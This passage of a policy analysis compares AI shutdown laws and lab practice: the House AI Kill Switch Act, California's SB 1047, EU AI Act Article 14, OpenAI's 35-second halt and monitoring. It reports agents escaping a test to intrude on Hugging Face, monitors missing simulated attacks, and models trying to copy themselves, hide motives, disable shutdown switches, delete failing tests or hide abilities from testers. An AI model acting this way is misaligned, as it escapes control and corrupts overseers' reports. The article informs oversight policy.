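A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That might not deter a large developer, since one with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, but the Attorney General could also take the company to court. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown system failed in an emergency might argue that it had a month to repair the system. Drills could reveal such a defect earlier, but the bill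 doesn't itself require them.

### Whether it would have applied in 2026

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the government's use of an export law in June to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text doesn't fit either event well.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the intrusion began inside a test. DHS might reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the main model in the intrusion was unreleased.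 DHS could change that limit, since it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But the bill does not tell DHS to update the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

According to Lieu's office, the government acted in June because of how well Anthropic's models could hack. The bill would allow an emergency order only after an incident, so a dangerous ability alone would not be enough.

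In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California and the European Union

California came close to adopting a clearer definition in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included copies combined with other software, which could cover a model inside an agent's runtime. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly" and a written account of when they would do so. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's models.

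Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the House bill's $100 million threshold, because a cheap model with access to a hospital's systems can do more harm than an expensive one that only answers questions.

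The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use, the approach Newsom seemed to prefer. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

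Of the three texts, only Article 14 covers the state a system is left in when it stops, which matters for half-finished work such as the price conversion described earlier. But it doesn't define what makes a state safe, and unlike the EU's rules for machines, it sets no conditions for restarting.

| Text | What must stop | How fast | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, users' access or the whole system | As soon as practicable | The company confirms and DHS verifies |
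| SB 1047 | Training and operation of the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them | Promptly | An outside auditor reviews compliance each year |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The high-risk system in use | No stated time | The system is assessed before sale, but nobody has to verify each stop |

None of the three explicitly requires anyone to find an agent's leftover schedules, withdraw its credentials or deal with its external effects.

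### What OpenAI's 35 seconds covers

Laboratories have set themselves more exact targets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the limit applies to research workloads, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

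Thirty-five seconds is quick for a research job but would be slow for an agent that trades shares. At its average rate, Knight Capital's system could have made about 52,000 trades in that time. The figure covers only the model's output, so programs that agents have already launched could run for longer.

The time a shutdown takes is counted from the order, which may come long after the trouble begins. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure as of August. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. If each step took the full time, the model would stop after an hour and 35 seconds. That is still much faster than the response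 on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stops.

OpenAI told Axios that it wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the half hour of human checking. But false alarms would then cause more interruptions. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

A fast halt doesn't help if monitoring misses the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring detected eight attacks every time and never detected 20. The attacks were specially designed, so the results don't show how often ordinary misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

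A halt system must also track jobs, which is at least as important as stopping them, because a central switch can't stop a job that is missing from its list. In July, OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint that was still in use. On 9 November, it introduced Control Room, which its news page, *Safety*, calls "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted what agents can reach. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused inference for research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then considered each workload separately before letting it resume. This resembles lockout more closely than the 35-second halt does, because a job stayed off until someone had a reason to release it. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Such a suspension prevents new effects on outside systems, but does not stop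 or remove work an agent has already placed there.

Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, comes closest to dealing with credentials among the measures Axios describes. It can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. As with Khan's SoundGate, that can be true only of actions that must pass through the product's controls.

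### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Supporters of the House bill argue that no US law guarantees that a developer can stop its own model. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring that ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, makes the plausible but unproven prediction that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work. In response to the worry about innovation, Lieu says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the bill would not slow down how companies build their models.

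Supporters can draw a better argument from the June episode. The government could already force a model out of use, but its method was clumsy. An order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The House bill would allow smaller steps, such as suspending particular accounts, and DHS would have to consider others when writing its rules, including slowing a model or disabling one ability.

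Even so, a shutdown could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on the models. Senator Rand Paul made a similar objection in September, when he blocked another bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

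The House bill partly addresses this. When writing its rules, DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident. That clause does not explicitly require DHS to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do, though Congress could easily add that requirement.

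Others worry about who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would make the decision. DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but they serve the same president. The definition of an incident is also broad, and includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault might qualify, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident.

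The bill's safeguards would mostly apply after DHS had issued an order. DHS would have to report each order to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless the court suspended the order.

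Kennedy's bill would avoid this risk by leaving the switch with the companies. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the run that led to the intrusion, and a company that would lose money from a shutdown has a reason to wait. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Congress could require companies to maintain a shutdown capability and prove that it works, and decide separately whether the government may order its use.

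### Copies outside the developer's reach

A developer can switch off a model only if the developer controls the computers running it or access to it. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines. Lieu says the bill as written would not affect these "open-weight" models, which he calls a difficult problem because people can change them however they like after release. This gap is becoming more important because, according to Lieu's office, Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are quickly catching up with the leading American ones.

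A closed model can also escape its developer's control if somebody steals the weights or the model copies itself. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. The House bill counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so DHS could issue an order. But the order would bind the company, and the copy might be running on servers in another country. SB 1047 made this limit explicit by covering only models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

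In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested controlling the chips instead, by making AI chips that work only with a valid licence. A licence that expired unless someone renewed it would work like the leases described earlier, and it could stop a copy without anyone having to find it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against attack, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones. Chips already in use without it would keep working. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off a great deal of legitimate computing, so misuse is a bigger worry than it is with the House bill.

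The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would instead forbid systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders. This would avoid the need for a switch that works on a system able to defeat it. But regulators would have to recognise the ability before the system used it, and a system that could evade a shutdown might also be able to hide this ability from its testers.
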